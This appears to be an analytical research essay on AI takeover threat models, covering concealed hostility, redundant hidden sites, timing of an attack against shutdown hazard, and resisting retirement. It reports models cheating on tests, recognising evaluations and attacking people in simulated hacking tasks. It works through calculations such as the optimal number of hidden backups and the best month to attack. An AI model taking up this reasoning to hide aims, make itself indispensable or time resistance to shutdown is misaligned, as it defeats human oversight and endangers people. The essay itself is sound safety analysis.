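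For a misaligned AI, the equivalent of an attack would be people switching it off, refusing to deploy it or banning systems like it. In the model, perfect concealment does not rule out such a response, because a defender without proof should still attack when the probability of a hidden build-up is greater than *c*/*g*. If people thought that losing to an AI would be a thousand times worse than doing without it, any probability above one in a thousand would be enough. The AI could not reassure people who were already that suspicious, because with a likelihood ratio of 1 its good behaviour carries no information. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would be a response of this kind, since MIRI can argue for it without catching a particular system plotting.

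People might not behave like the defender in the model. The defender knows that the challenger would benefit from a build-up and is unsure only whether one is under way, whereas many people doubt that AI systems have aims of their own at all. Humans are also not a single player. A company can shut down its own model but not a competitor's, and every shutdown of a system that turns out to be harmless would make the next one harder to justify.

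An AI could also increase what humans would lose by attacking it. In the model, if the defender lost 50% by attacking instead of 20%, it would lose more than the challenger's build-up could take away, so the defender would never attack and the challenger would always build up. An AI that ran hospitals and power grids would make a shutdown more harmful to people in the same way. Of the two conditions in MIRI's phrase "indispensable or undetectable", being indispensable helps the AI more, because it gives people a reason not to act on their suspicions, which being undetectable does not. The model also assumes that an attack works, at least for a time, but an attack would be little threat to an AI with copies out of reach.

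Debs and Monteiro also consider whether the defender could keep the peace by making concessions. In a longer version of the game, it can offer the challenger a generous share in every round on condition that the challenger does not build up. But the more generous the offer, the more the defender would gain by attacking instead of giving up that share. For some costs and probabilities of detection, no offer satisfies both sides, however much they care about the future.

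### An opponent of unknown strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies a related theory of war to AI. According to this theory, from the political scientist James Fearon, war is wasteful, so there is normally some deal that both sides should prefer. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, each would get 40% of the original stakes on average by fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40%.

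No deal can satisfy both sides when they disagree enough about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects to get 56% from a war, and no split can give them both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, the weapons might be mostly digital, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume AIs can never be more than obedient tools.

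Poor measurement helps an AI that is hiding hostile aims, since people who underestimate it will see less need to act. But it also makes the treacherous turn riskier for the AI, which must judge when it is strong enough to win. The same lack of precedent makes its own estimate less reliable. It knows more about its abilities than people do, but it cannot rehearse realistically without revealing them. A premature attempt would be a *warning shot*, alerting people while they can still respond.

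Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict are no longer useful for much stronger systems, just as they wouldn't be for a person stepping on an anthill. He argues that humans can expect AIs to keep getting stronger, so they cannot trust an AI to keep any agreement it makes today, and this can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other. Debs and Monteiro, by contrast, find that full transparency preserves peace because the threat of attack deters the challenger from building up. The disagreement depends on where the growth in power comes from. Their challenger can choose not to arm, whereas much of the growth in AI capability comes from companies that train bigger models, and threatening an AI would not stop its developer from improving it.

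### Earlier and clumsier models

Barak has another reason to doubt that hostility would stay hidden. He points out that developers release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and that a takeover would need several abilities that will probably arrive at different times. A model would also need inclinations such as resisting attempts to change its goals and acting covertly for ends nobody gave it. If training fails to remove these inclinations, Barak expects them to grow gradually across generations. Models with some of these inclinations but little skill would then misbehave visibly long before any model could take over.

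On his account, a treacherous turn would need an implausible early model that cared about nothing except taking over the world, saw its successors as allies, and waited quietly for one of them to be strong enough. A model with more ordinary bad aims would have plenty of smaller reasons to lie, cheat or steal in the meantime.

Critics of this view reply that a capable system would not give itself away early, because doing so is an obviously bad strategy. The models that people catch are by definition the ones that are bad at hiding, so they may not tell us much about the others. In one version of this reply, misaligned models can reliably hide above some level of ability, X, and can take over above another level, Y. If X is much lower than Y, people can study misaligned models only below X, and whatever they learn has to keep working all the way up to Y. Models just below X would also be hard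 to catch, so researchers could not easily tell whether a remedy had removed the hostility or only improved the concealment. The critics also question the claim that a model is unlikely to wait for a successor. If misaligned models do not mind which of them takes over, a weak one loses nothing by waiting.

Barak accepts that hidden scheming and collusion between models are among the hardest things to study, and that the research may show the problem getting worse. But he thinks researchers can learn a good deal from current and upcoming models.

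Järviniemi and colleagues have produced something close to a test of his prediction. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the test. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. So far this is what Barak would expect, since the misbehaviour increased with capability and was easy to see. It was less easy to see in advance. Anthropic's own behavioural tests had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. (The gap between those two may be somewhat exaggerated, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue.)

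When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not attack, they mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 therefore had a perfect record partly because it did not expect an attack to work. Someone who looked only at its behaviour might have called it safe, and would have learned little about what a more capable model with the same inclinations would do. This resembles the first half of a treacherous turn, except that GPT-5.5 was not hiding anything and the researchers could read its reasons.

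After Mythos 5, the rates for Anthropic's models fell sharply, to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Better training would explain this, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests. If the critics are right about the threshold X, rates of visible misbehaviour would fall in a similar way as models passed it.

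Recognizing a test can also bias a model's results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody real was at risk, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack outside a simulation. This question matters least for Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real person.

### Counting what people catch

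Researchers find deception in recent models whenever they look carefully. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five leading models it tested had cheated in its cyber tests. Most of them did not admit it when questioned, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These results support the part of premise 2 that says AIs will deceive people without being told to, but they do not show that AIs can deceive well, because researchers caught every reported case.

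The number of cases people catch depends on how many occurred and on the chance of catching each one, which nobody knows. Ten known cases could be all there were, or 1% of a thousand. UK AISI tried to estimate how much its automatic monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. That is sensible, but it only measures how well the monitor catches the kinds of cheating that people can also recognise. AISI describes its figures as lower bounds. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. Such a search has the same limitation, because it can find only what its designers know how to look for.

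A test that finds no sabotage is equally hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. That result is reassuring if a model that set out to sabotage research would do so clumsily, but the researchers would have got the same result if it recognised the test and behaved well, or sabotaged the work too subtly for them to confirm.

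## Securing redundancy and resources in advance

An AI could hide its aims perfectly and still lose if people responded to its first open move in a way it had not expected. Under premise 3 of the counter-reply, the AI would not need to predict their response if it had enough copies, sites and supplies for some to survive whatever people did.

A planner can use redundancy in place of foresight, just as someone who packs both an umbrella and sun cream can ignore the forecast. *Redundancy* means having several copies, sites or sources of supply, so that losing some does not end the plan. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who doubts that a lone AI could conquer the world, asks how it could do so "if it can't even predict the weather for next week". One of his readers replied that it would not have to if "your plan will work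 no matter what the weather is like".

### Twenty sites

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI runs copies of itself at 20 sites, and people then try to destroy them. Each site has a 90% chance of being destroyed, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all 20 are destroyed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 44 sites, it would be less than 1%. The AI can calculate this without knowing which sites people will find first, or how.

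The calculation depends heavily on the sites failing independently. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables all the backups at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that people's response causes one. The chance of losing everything is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 38%. Adding sites shrinks only the second part of the sum, so the total can't fall below 30% however many the AI adds. If the AI instead kept its 20 sites and halved the chance of a common-cause failure to 15%, the total would fall to about 25%.

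An AI with redundant sites would not need to predict which ones people will shut down, but it would need to predict what could shut them all down together. Ten governments could agree to close the sites in their countries, for example, even though none could close them all alone. Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that disables one may disable them all.

Rule changes are most dangerous to a planner when a single change disables both its plan and its backups. A court order that closes one data centre affects only that site, so an AI with 19 others can absorb the loss. But when the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning's nickel trades, Elliott lost every trade it had made there that morning, and would have lost any backup trades made there too.

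Governments might have some responses that affect many copies of a rogue AI at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways to respond to one that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics, and deploying specialised AI tools against it. Vermeer chose options that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone. None is certain to reach every copy, and cutting the internet would isolate the copies from one another without destroying them.

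The first two would also do great harm to people, who rely on the same networks and electronics. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. If an AI has enough redundancy to withstand every response that does little harm, it does not need to make the others impossible, because people may hesitate too long before using them. The 30% in the example therefore combines two unknowns, whether any response could reach every site and whether people would be willing to use it. If that figure were 5%, the chance of losing all 20 sites would be only about 17%.

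### The risk in each new site

Every backup site also needs computers, electricity and usually somebody's money, and people may notice any of these. If people have a 2% chance of noticing each site, they have a 33% chance of noticing at least one of 20. With the 44 sites that cut the independent risk below 1%, that chance rises to 59%.

The table combines the two risks, on the harsh assumption that a single discovery ends the plan.

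| Sites | Chance of losing all, with no common cause | Chance of losing all, with a 30% common cause | Chance that people notice at least one in advance | Chance that the AI goes unnoticed and keeps at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 71% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% | 18% | 37% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 33% | 41% |
| 40 | 1% | 31% | 55% | 31% |

The AI's chance, shown in the last column, peaks at 41% with 17 sites. Beyond that, each new site adds more risk of discovery than protection. If these were its odds, an AI would be making a mistake by backing itself up everywhere, as pessimists sometimes imagine.

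A superior planner would presumably be better at avoiding notice. If each site had a 0.2% chance of being noticed, the planner would do best with 38 sites and would succeed about 64% of the time. That is a large improvement, but even perfect concealment could not raise its success rate above 70%, because the common-cause response would still work 30% of the time.

The assumption that one discovery is fatal probably understates the AI's chances. People may notice an unexplained bill or an unfamiliar program and dismiss it, just as they can see a model misbehave and accept its excuse. But assuming that discoveries are independent makes the AI's chances look too good, because once people have found one hidden site, they know what to look for and can find the rest more easily.

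### Resources that people hand over

The pessimists can object that most of this preparation need not be secret. Another of Hoel's readers thought that an AI was unlikely to escape confinement and raise a robot army, and that humanity would more probably hand over control voluntarily. The reader cited Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, which describes a future in which people cannot resist leaving their decisions to a superior AI. They might end up as helpless without it as people today would be without electricity.

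RAND lists the expected returns from advanced AI as large gains in economic productivity, military capability and national power, along with faster scientific progress. Companies and governments are tempted to give AI systems money, access and responsibility because if they refused, they would lose some of these gains to competitors that agreed.

In the example, suppose people willingly provide 15 of the 20 sites. The AI has to hide only the other five, and the chance that someone notices drops from 33% to 10%. It must still conceal what it plans to do with the 15, but it does not have to explain why it has them.

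But people know where those 15 sites are. If they cut the AI off from all of them, it has only the five hidden sites left, and it loses all five 59% of the time even without a common cause. Some of what people hand over would exist only in records that somebody else controls, as Elliott's trades did. Openly acquired resources are therefore poor backups against people who have decided to cut the AI off. They protect it mainly by giving people more to lose if they switch it off.

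They can also help the AI obtain things it would otherwise have to seize. This is one reason to limit in advance what an AI could gain control of. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for incidents in which people could not regain control by investing immediately in resilience, to restrict an AI's "attack surface", the set of systems it could exploit. Such limits would not require anyone to detect hostility first, but they would compete with the incentives that RAND describes.

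### Chess with missing pieces

How much preparation an AI needs depends on its starting position. Hoel imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans work on. He writes that one of the world's best chess players could hope for a draw at most against it. But he argues that if the AI had only its king and pawns, even a casual player like him would win easily by trading pieces until it had nothing left. He also thinks great human players of the strategy game StarCraft would probably beat it consistently if it started 30 seconds late.

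Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation on Earth. Humans begin with bases all over the map, and the AI begins with a single drone. He calls this a Kobayashi Maru, after a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win, and adds that an intelligent AI would recognise it as one.

Hoel does not test any of these contests, but chess players have long played at *odds*, where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish at full strength. He put his rating at about 1,100, which would give him less than one chance in a million from an equal start. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without two bishops. When only a rook was missing, he needed some 20 games to get a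 draw and another 30 to get a win. He lost every game when only a knight was missing.

His queen-odds result partly reflects the design of Stockfish, which chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. That assumption is a poor guide when the engine's position is lost against best play. Developers have trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play at odds by exploiting human mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but beating an opponent with bad habits requires studying those habits.

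Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a human now needs to be close to international master strength to break even with the Leela engine in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, when Leela plays without its queen. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Leela, starting without a knight, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in blitz in 2025. According to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected the next match, in which Leela started without a rook, to be much easier, but he lost it 9.5–4.5.

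In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match against a version that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that several grandmasters and many international masters failed over several days. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Nobody else managed even an equal score.

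In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a discussion among chess programmers, Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little because people make blind errors at that speed. Humans do better in longer games. In Jerusalem in November 2025, players with an average rating of 2,166 had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against an engine playing without a rook. The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of about 2,320. In blitz at the same odds, it had performed at about 2,900 against players from the world's top 50.

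Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. If the usual rating formula holds, Magnus Carlsen would then score about 80% with an extra knight, compared with less than 2% from an equal start.

Both sides of the dispute can find support here. Hoel is right that a big enough handicap defeats any amount of skill, so even a superior planner needs resources. His example of a side with only a king and pawns is a far bigger handicap than Leela could overcome. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess reports beating the engine after about nine attempts when it lacked both knights and both bishops. The commenter explained that the engine had so few pieces left that a beginner could check each of its possible moves for danger.

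But people have repeatedly misjudged how big the handicap must be. As recently as 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* noted that no grandmaster had ever lost an official knight-odds match with 15 minutes a side and ten seconds added per move. Leela's success in exploiting human mistakes suggests that foresight can make up for missing resources as well as the reverse. Humans also had to play almost perfectly to benefit from their extra material. Nobody won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

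A chess player can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, but an AI that begins with the equivalent of a lone drone might gather many more resources before anyone knows there is a contest. This difference between odds chess and a real conflict matters a great deal for premise 3. titotal limits his argument to a rogue AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. One of his readers replied that no superintelligence would let humans find out about the fight until it had already guaranteed victory. If so, Hoel's drone represents only the resources the AI starts with. But each resource it gathers after that either makes it more likely to be noticed or comes from people who can take it back.

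### Carrying on without people

An AI's sites might all share another weakness, their dependence on people to keep them running. RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

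The redundancy argument also applies to people. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of the population would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. An AI that wanted extinction would itself have to find a common cause of failure that reached even the most isolated communities. The team concluded that this would be extremely hard, though not impossible.

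Vermeer concludes that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless it met four conditions. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support.

According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the AI would need to "survive and operate without human maintainers". If enough people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Twenty sites would be no safer than one if they all relied on the same power stations and the same supply of spare parts. If the AI killed the people who maintain that infrastructure, all its sites would fail for the same reason, which is known as a common-cause failure.

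The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people than extinction would require. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted. This is a fair criticism of using extinction as the test, since losing control would itself be a catastrophe. The Dutch example is less helpful for explaining how an AI would gain control, because Germany already had an invading army in the country.

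If the AI took control instead of killing everyone, it could also keep its human maintainers. But it would then depend on them, and they could still change the rules by stopping work, sabotaging equipment or doing their jobs badly. To be safe, it would need either their lasting obedience or machines that could replace them.

Robots might eventually provide the second. RAND warns in a report on robotics and advanced AI that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. People would have bought those robots openly for ordinary work, so the AI would not have had to build or hide them. It would still need them to run power stations and make spare parts, including parts for other robots. Until the AI controlled the updates, manufacturers could use them to switch the robots off.

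## When to act: the costs of waiting and of moving early

An AI that is secretly gathering copies, money and machines must at some point decide that it has enough. According to Premise 4 of the counter-reply, it can choose a moment when human responses will come too late. Waiting helps, because a better-prepared AI is harder to stop. But in each month that it waits, people might discover what it is doing, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. The chance of this per unit of time is the *hazard of waiting*, and it may force an AI to move before it is ready.

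### Saving a surprise

Generals and spymasters faced this problem long before AI. A government that has broken an enemy's code can use what it reads to win a battle, but the enemy may then guess that the code is broken and change it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described the same choice with double agents, spies and new weapons in *The rational timing of surprise* (1979). Using any of them risks revealing it, so its owner has to judge whether a more important occasion will come later.

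In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Rumen Iliev adapted this model to attacks on computer systems. The attacker has a *resource*, a way of exploiting a flaw that the target does not know about. Its use depends on three quantities:

- *Stealth* (*S*) is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence* (*P*) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker holds it back.
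- The *threshold* (*T*) is the lowest stakes for which the attacker will use it.

The attacker knows today's stakes. It also knows how likely different stakes are in future, but not when they will arise. Let *F* be the probability that the stakes in any period reach the threshold, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* the value today of one unit of gain in the next period. The value of the resource, *V*, is then

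*V* = *F*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *F*)*wPV*

The first term covers periods when the attacker uses the resource, gains *G* and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods when the attacker holds it back. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *FG* / [1 − *wP* + *Fw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. An attacker with a threshold of 3 acts on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average when it acts. The numerator is therefore 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the resource is worth 5.77. No other threshold does better, though a threshold of 2 comes close at 5.75. Waiting for a six would cut the value to 2.94.

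When persistence is low, the attacker should use the resource early. If persistence is 0.1 (and stealth half of that), the best policy is to act on any roll, because the resource will probably be useless next year. If persistence is 1, the best policy is to wait for a roll of 4 or more. Higher stealth, unlike higher persistence, favors acting sooner, since an attacker that can use a resource repeatedly has less reason to save it.

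A takeover attempt has almost no stealth in this sense, because an AI that fails openly is unlikely to get a second try. If stealth is zero and the AI values the future as much as the present, it should wait for a six when persistence is 0.99, but act on anything above a one when persistence is 0.5.

Axelrod and Iliev tested the model against real cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, relied on four unknown software flaws, so its persistence was probably low. The attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months. The code then spread beyond its target, probably to the attackers' surprise, and people who ran power stations and factories elsewhere learned that such sabotage was possible.

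Under the model, China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 was a mistake. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials and cut off the supply after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released him within three days. But the halt prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere, and China's hold over the market would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it. The investment did not end the dependence on China, since manufacturers abroad still ran short when China restricted exports again in 2025.

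The model also implies that people who save their best surprises for important occasions will look predictable until one comes along. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about their opponents just when the stakes become high. An AI that learned how people respond by watching them handle small incidents could make the same mistake, because it would have seen only what they do when little is at stake. The Hunts were in this position when the silver exchanges had only raised margins.

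### Attacking now or never

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period it keeps running. In each period, people shut it down for good with probability *s*. The AI values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1.

If the AI never attacks, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)). If it attacks at once, it pays a one-time cost *C*, misses the first period's reward and then runs safely for ever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. Attacking is therefore better whenever

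*C* < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*))

With γ at 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1% per period, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk. With γ at 0.9 and a risk of 10%, it would give up only about 3.7. With γ at 0.5, it would not attack even if it had to give up nothing to do so and faced a 50% risk of shutdown each period, because it cares too little about the future.

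Saklakov assumes, for simplicity, that every takeover attempt succeeds. That is the point in dispute, so the figure of 48.75 cannot support premise 4. We can relax the assumption by supposing that an attempt succeeds with probability *q* and that an AI which fails gets nothing. Even if attacking costs nothing, the AI in the first example should then attack only if 99*q* is more than 50.25, which requires a 51% chance of success. The required chance depends heavily on the risk of shutdown:

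| Shutdown risk per period (γ = 0.99) | Expected reward from never attacking | Chance of success needed to make attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |

An AI that faces little threat from people should attack only if it is almost certain to succeed, but one that expects them to switch it off soon should attack even with a one-in-ten chance of success.

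The same logic makes deterrence work better between nuclear powers than it might against an AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the condition for a nuclear first strike. The prize must be worth more than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *I* is the attacker's loss from striking and *D* is its loss from retaliation. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 when the strike has a 50% chance of working, but only about 22 when it has a 90% chance. Retaliation deters a country because it can expect to survive if it holds back, whereas an AI that is about to be replaced has much less to lose.

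Saklakov also considers what people would do if they knew the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, they should shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. Peace requires an AI that would be worse off fighting, but it need not have good aims. In the table, an AI with a 1% shutdown risk and a 40% chance of winning does better by cooperating, however hostile it is. Saklakov accepts that strong enough controls could make an AI worse off fighting.

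In his model, if an AI should attack at all, it should attack immediately, because its chance of success and its costs never change. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI grew more capable over time, which is the case the counter-reply addresses.

### How long to wait

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attack at time *t* would succeed, and let *h* be the hazard of waiting, which we can take as constant for now. The chance that nobody has stopped the AI by time *t* is e^(−*ht*), so its overall chance of winning, if it plans to attack at time *t*, is

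*p*(*t*)e^(−*ht*)

The slope of this curve is e^(−*ht*)[*p*′(*t*) − *hp*(*t*)], where *p*′(*t*) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. The slope is positive as long as *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*), the proportional growth rate of that chance, is greater than the hazard *h*. The AI should therefore wait until the two are equal and then attack.

Suppose the AI starts with a 5% chance of success and gains five percentage points a month until it reaches 100% in month 19. In month *t*, that chance grows at a proportional rate of 1/(1 + *t*). The AI should attack when that rate falls to *h*, which happens in month 1/*h* − 1, or in month 19 if that comes first.

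| Hazard per month | Best month to attack | Chance of success if it gets that far | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 100% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 19 | 100% | 83% |

A hazard of 0.1 means that people have roughly a 10% chance of stopping the AI each month. At that level, a perfectly rational AI would attack with a 50% chance of winning, even though it could be certain of victory ten months later. At a hazard of 0.5, it would attack after one month, with a 10% chance of winning. Premise 4 applies only to the last two rows, where it makes sense for the AI to wait until nothing people do will matter.

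The rule depends on how fast the chance of success grows relative to its present level, so weakness alone does not make an AI patient. If every chance in the example were a tenth as large, the best month at a hazard of 0.1 would still be month 9, and the AI would attack with a 5% chance of success. Overconfidence about its present strength would make the AI attack sooner. If it wrongly believed it already had a 50% chance, rising by five points a month, it would see no benefit in waiting at that hazard and would attack at once, with a true chance of 5%.

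This calculation applies to an AI that cares only about winning. An AI that could get part of what it wanted by trading with people or persuading them would have something to lose by attacking, so it should require better odds of winning before it attacked.

An AI can also lower the hazard by preparing more slowly. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) similarly models foreign agents who hold back to reduce their chance of discovery, and states that intervene only when spying exceeds a tacitly agreed level. But if the AI in the example halved its pace, gaining 2.5 points a month, it would have to cut the hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 to keep its 20% chance of winning. Preparing more slowly doesn't delay a newer model, so if half of the original hazard came from replacement, the AI would have to eliminate the risk of discovery to break even.

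### Replacement and patience

Developers retrain, update and retire models for many reasons other than suspicion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that advanced AI might bring, compares shutting down and updating a misbehaving model to a car recall. Even a model that hides its hostility may be replaced by a better one, or further training may accidentally change its aims. A company can also abandon a model shortly before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

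If an AI knew its retirement date, it would face a deadline instead of a steady hazard. If the AI in the example expected to be retired after six months and faced no other risks, it would do best to attack just before then, with a 35% chance of success. A hostile AI with no hope of achieving its goals beyond its own lifetime might attack at much worse odds, since it would lose everything by holding back.

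How a model responds to being retired gives people some evidence that ordinary safety tests do not. A hostile AI can behave well in a test and still win later, so passing is little evidence that a model is safe. But if a hostile AI accepts retirement without resisting, it permanently gives up its own chance to win. We should therefore think a model less likely to have been hostile if it had a real opportunity to resist and didn't. The inference is weak for models that had no such opportunity, and it fails if the model expected a successor to carry on its work.

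An AI that thinks its successors will share its aims has much less reason to hurry. Suppose replacement is the only hazard, at 0.1 a month. Suppose also that each new model has an 80% chance of sharing the old one's aims and can continue its plan. Only one replacement in five then ends the plan, so the effective hazard is 0.02 a month. The best time to attack moves from month 9 to month 19, and the chance that one of the models wins rises from 20% to 68%. Barak's critics have this case in mind when they say that a weak model loses nothing by waiting for a stronger one.

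But the AI would have to know what its successors will want. Developers cannot yet reliably predict the aims of the next model, and a current model may not be able to either. If people caught the AI and retrained it to remove its hostility, its successor would be especially unlikely to share its aims. Even small differences could matter, because an AI that wanted one particular outcome might regard a successor with slightly different aims as a rival.

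The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, writing for IAI, expects an AI to be far more patient. He argues that it may be functionally immortal, so decades of waiting would matter little to it. Meanwhile, it could become part of power grids, telecommunications, finance and healthcare, until people depended on it too much to resist.

An AI would have at least an even chance of surviving 20 years of waiting only if the hazard were no more than about 3.5% a year. At a hazard of 0.1 a month, its chance of surviving two years would be 9%. Waiting must also improve its chance of success enough to justify the risk. If an AI already had a 90% chance of success and needed ten more years to reach 99%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the hazard were below about 1% a year.

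Yampolskiy's scenario makes more sense if the hazard falls over time, as it might once people relied on the AI. An AI that survived its first few years might then be able to wait for decades. But the early years would still be dangerous. At a hazard of 0.1 a month, only about 30% of such AIs would survive the first year. And immortality would not help an AI whose owners kept replacing it, unless it controlled the replacements or could count on their loyalty.

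### Each side's fear of the other

The hazard also depends on what people expect the AI to do, and the AI's plans depend on what it expects them to do. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he fears the other is afraid of being shot.

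In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *a*, being surprised is worth −*a*, and a fight that both start is worth 0. Each side has some probability *q* of attacking even when it has no good reason to, through error or irrationality. A player who attacks can expect (1 − *q*)*a*, and one who holds back can expect (1 − *q*) − *qa*. Holding back is better as long as

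*q* < 1 − *a*

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack for no reason.

Schelling found that if both sides calculate and both know the numbers, their fears do not feed each other through a long chain of "he thinks that I think." When *q* is below the limit for both, neither has a reason to attack, and each knows this about the other, so there is nothing further to fear. When *q* is above the limit for either of them, both attack at once.

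Fear builds up between people who become more likely to shoot as they grow more nervous, but it can also build up between calm players who rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that fears an attack sets its system to react to weaker evidence so that it won't miss a real one. This causes more false alarms, any of which might lead it to attack, so the other side has good reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

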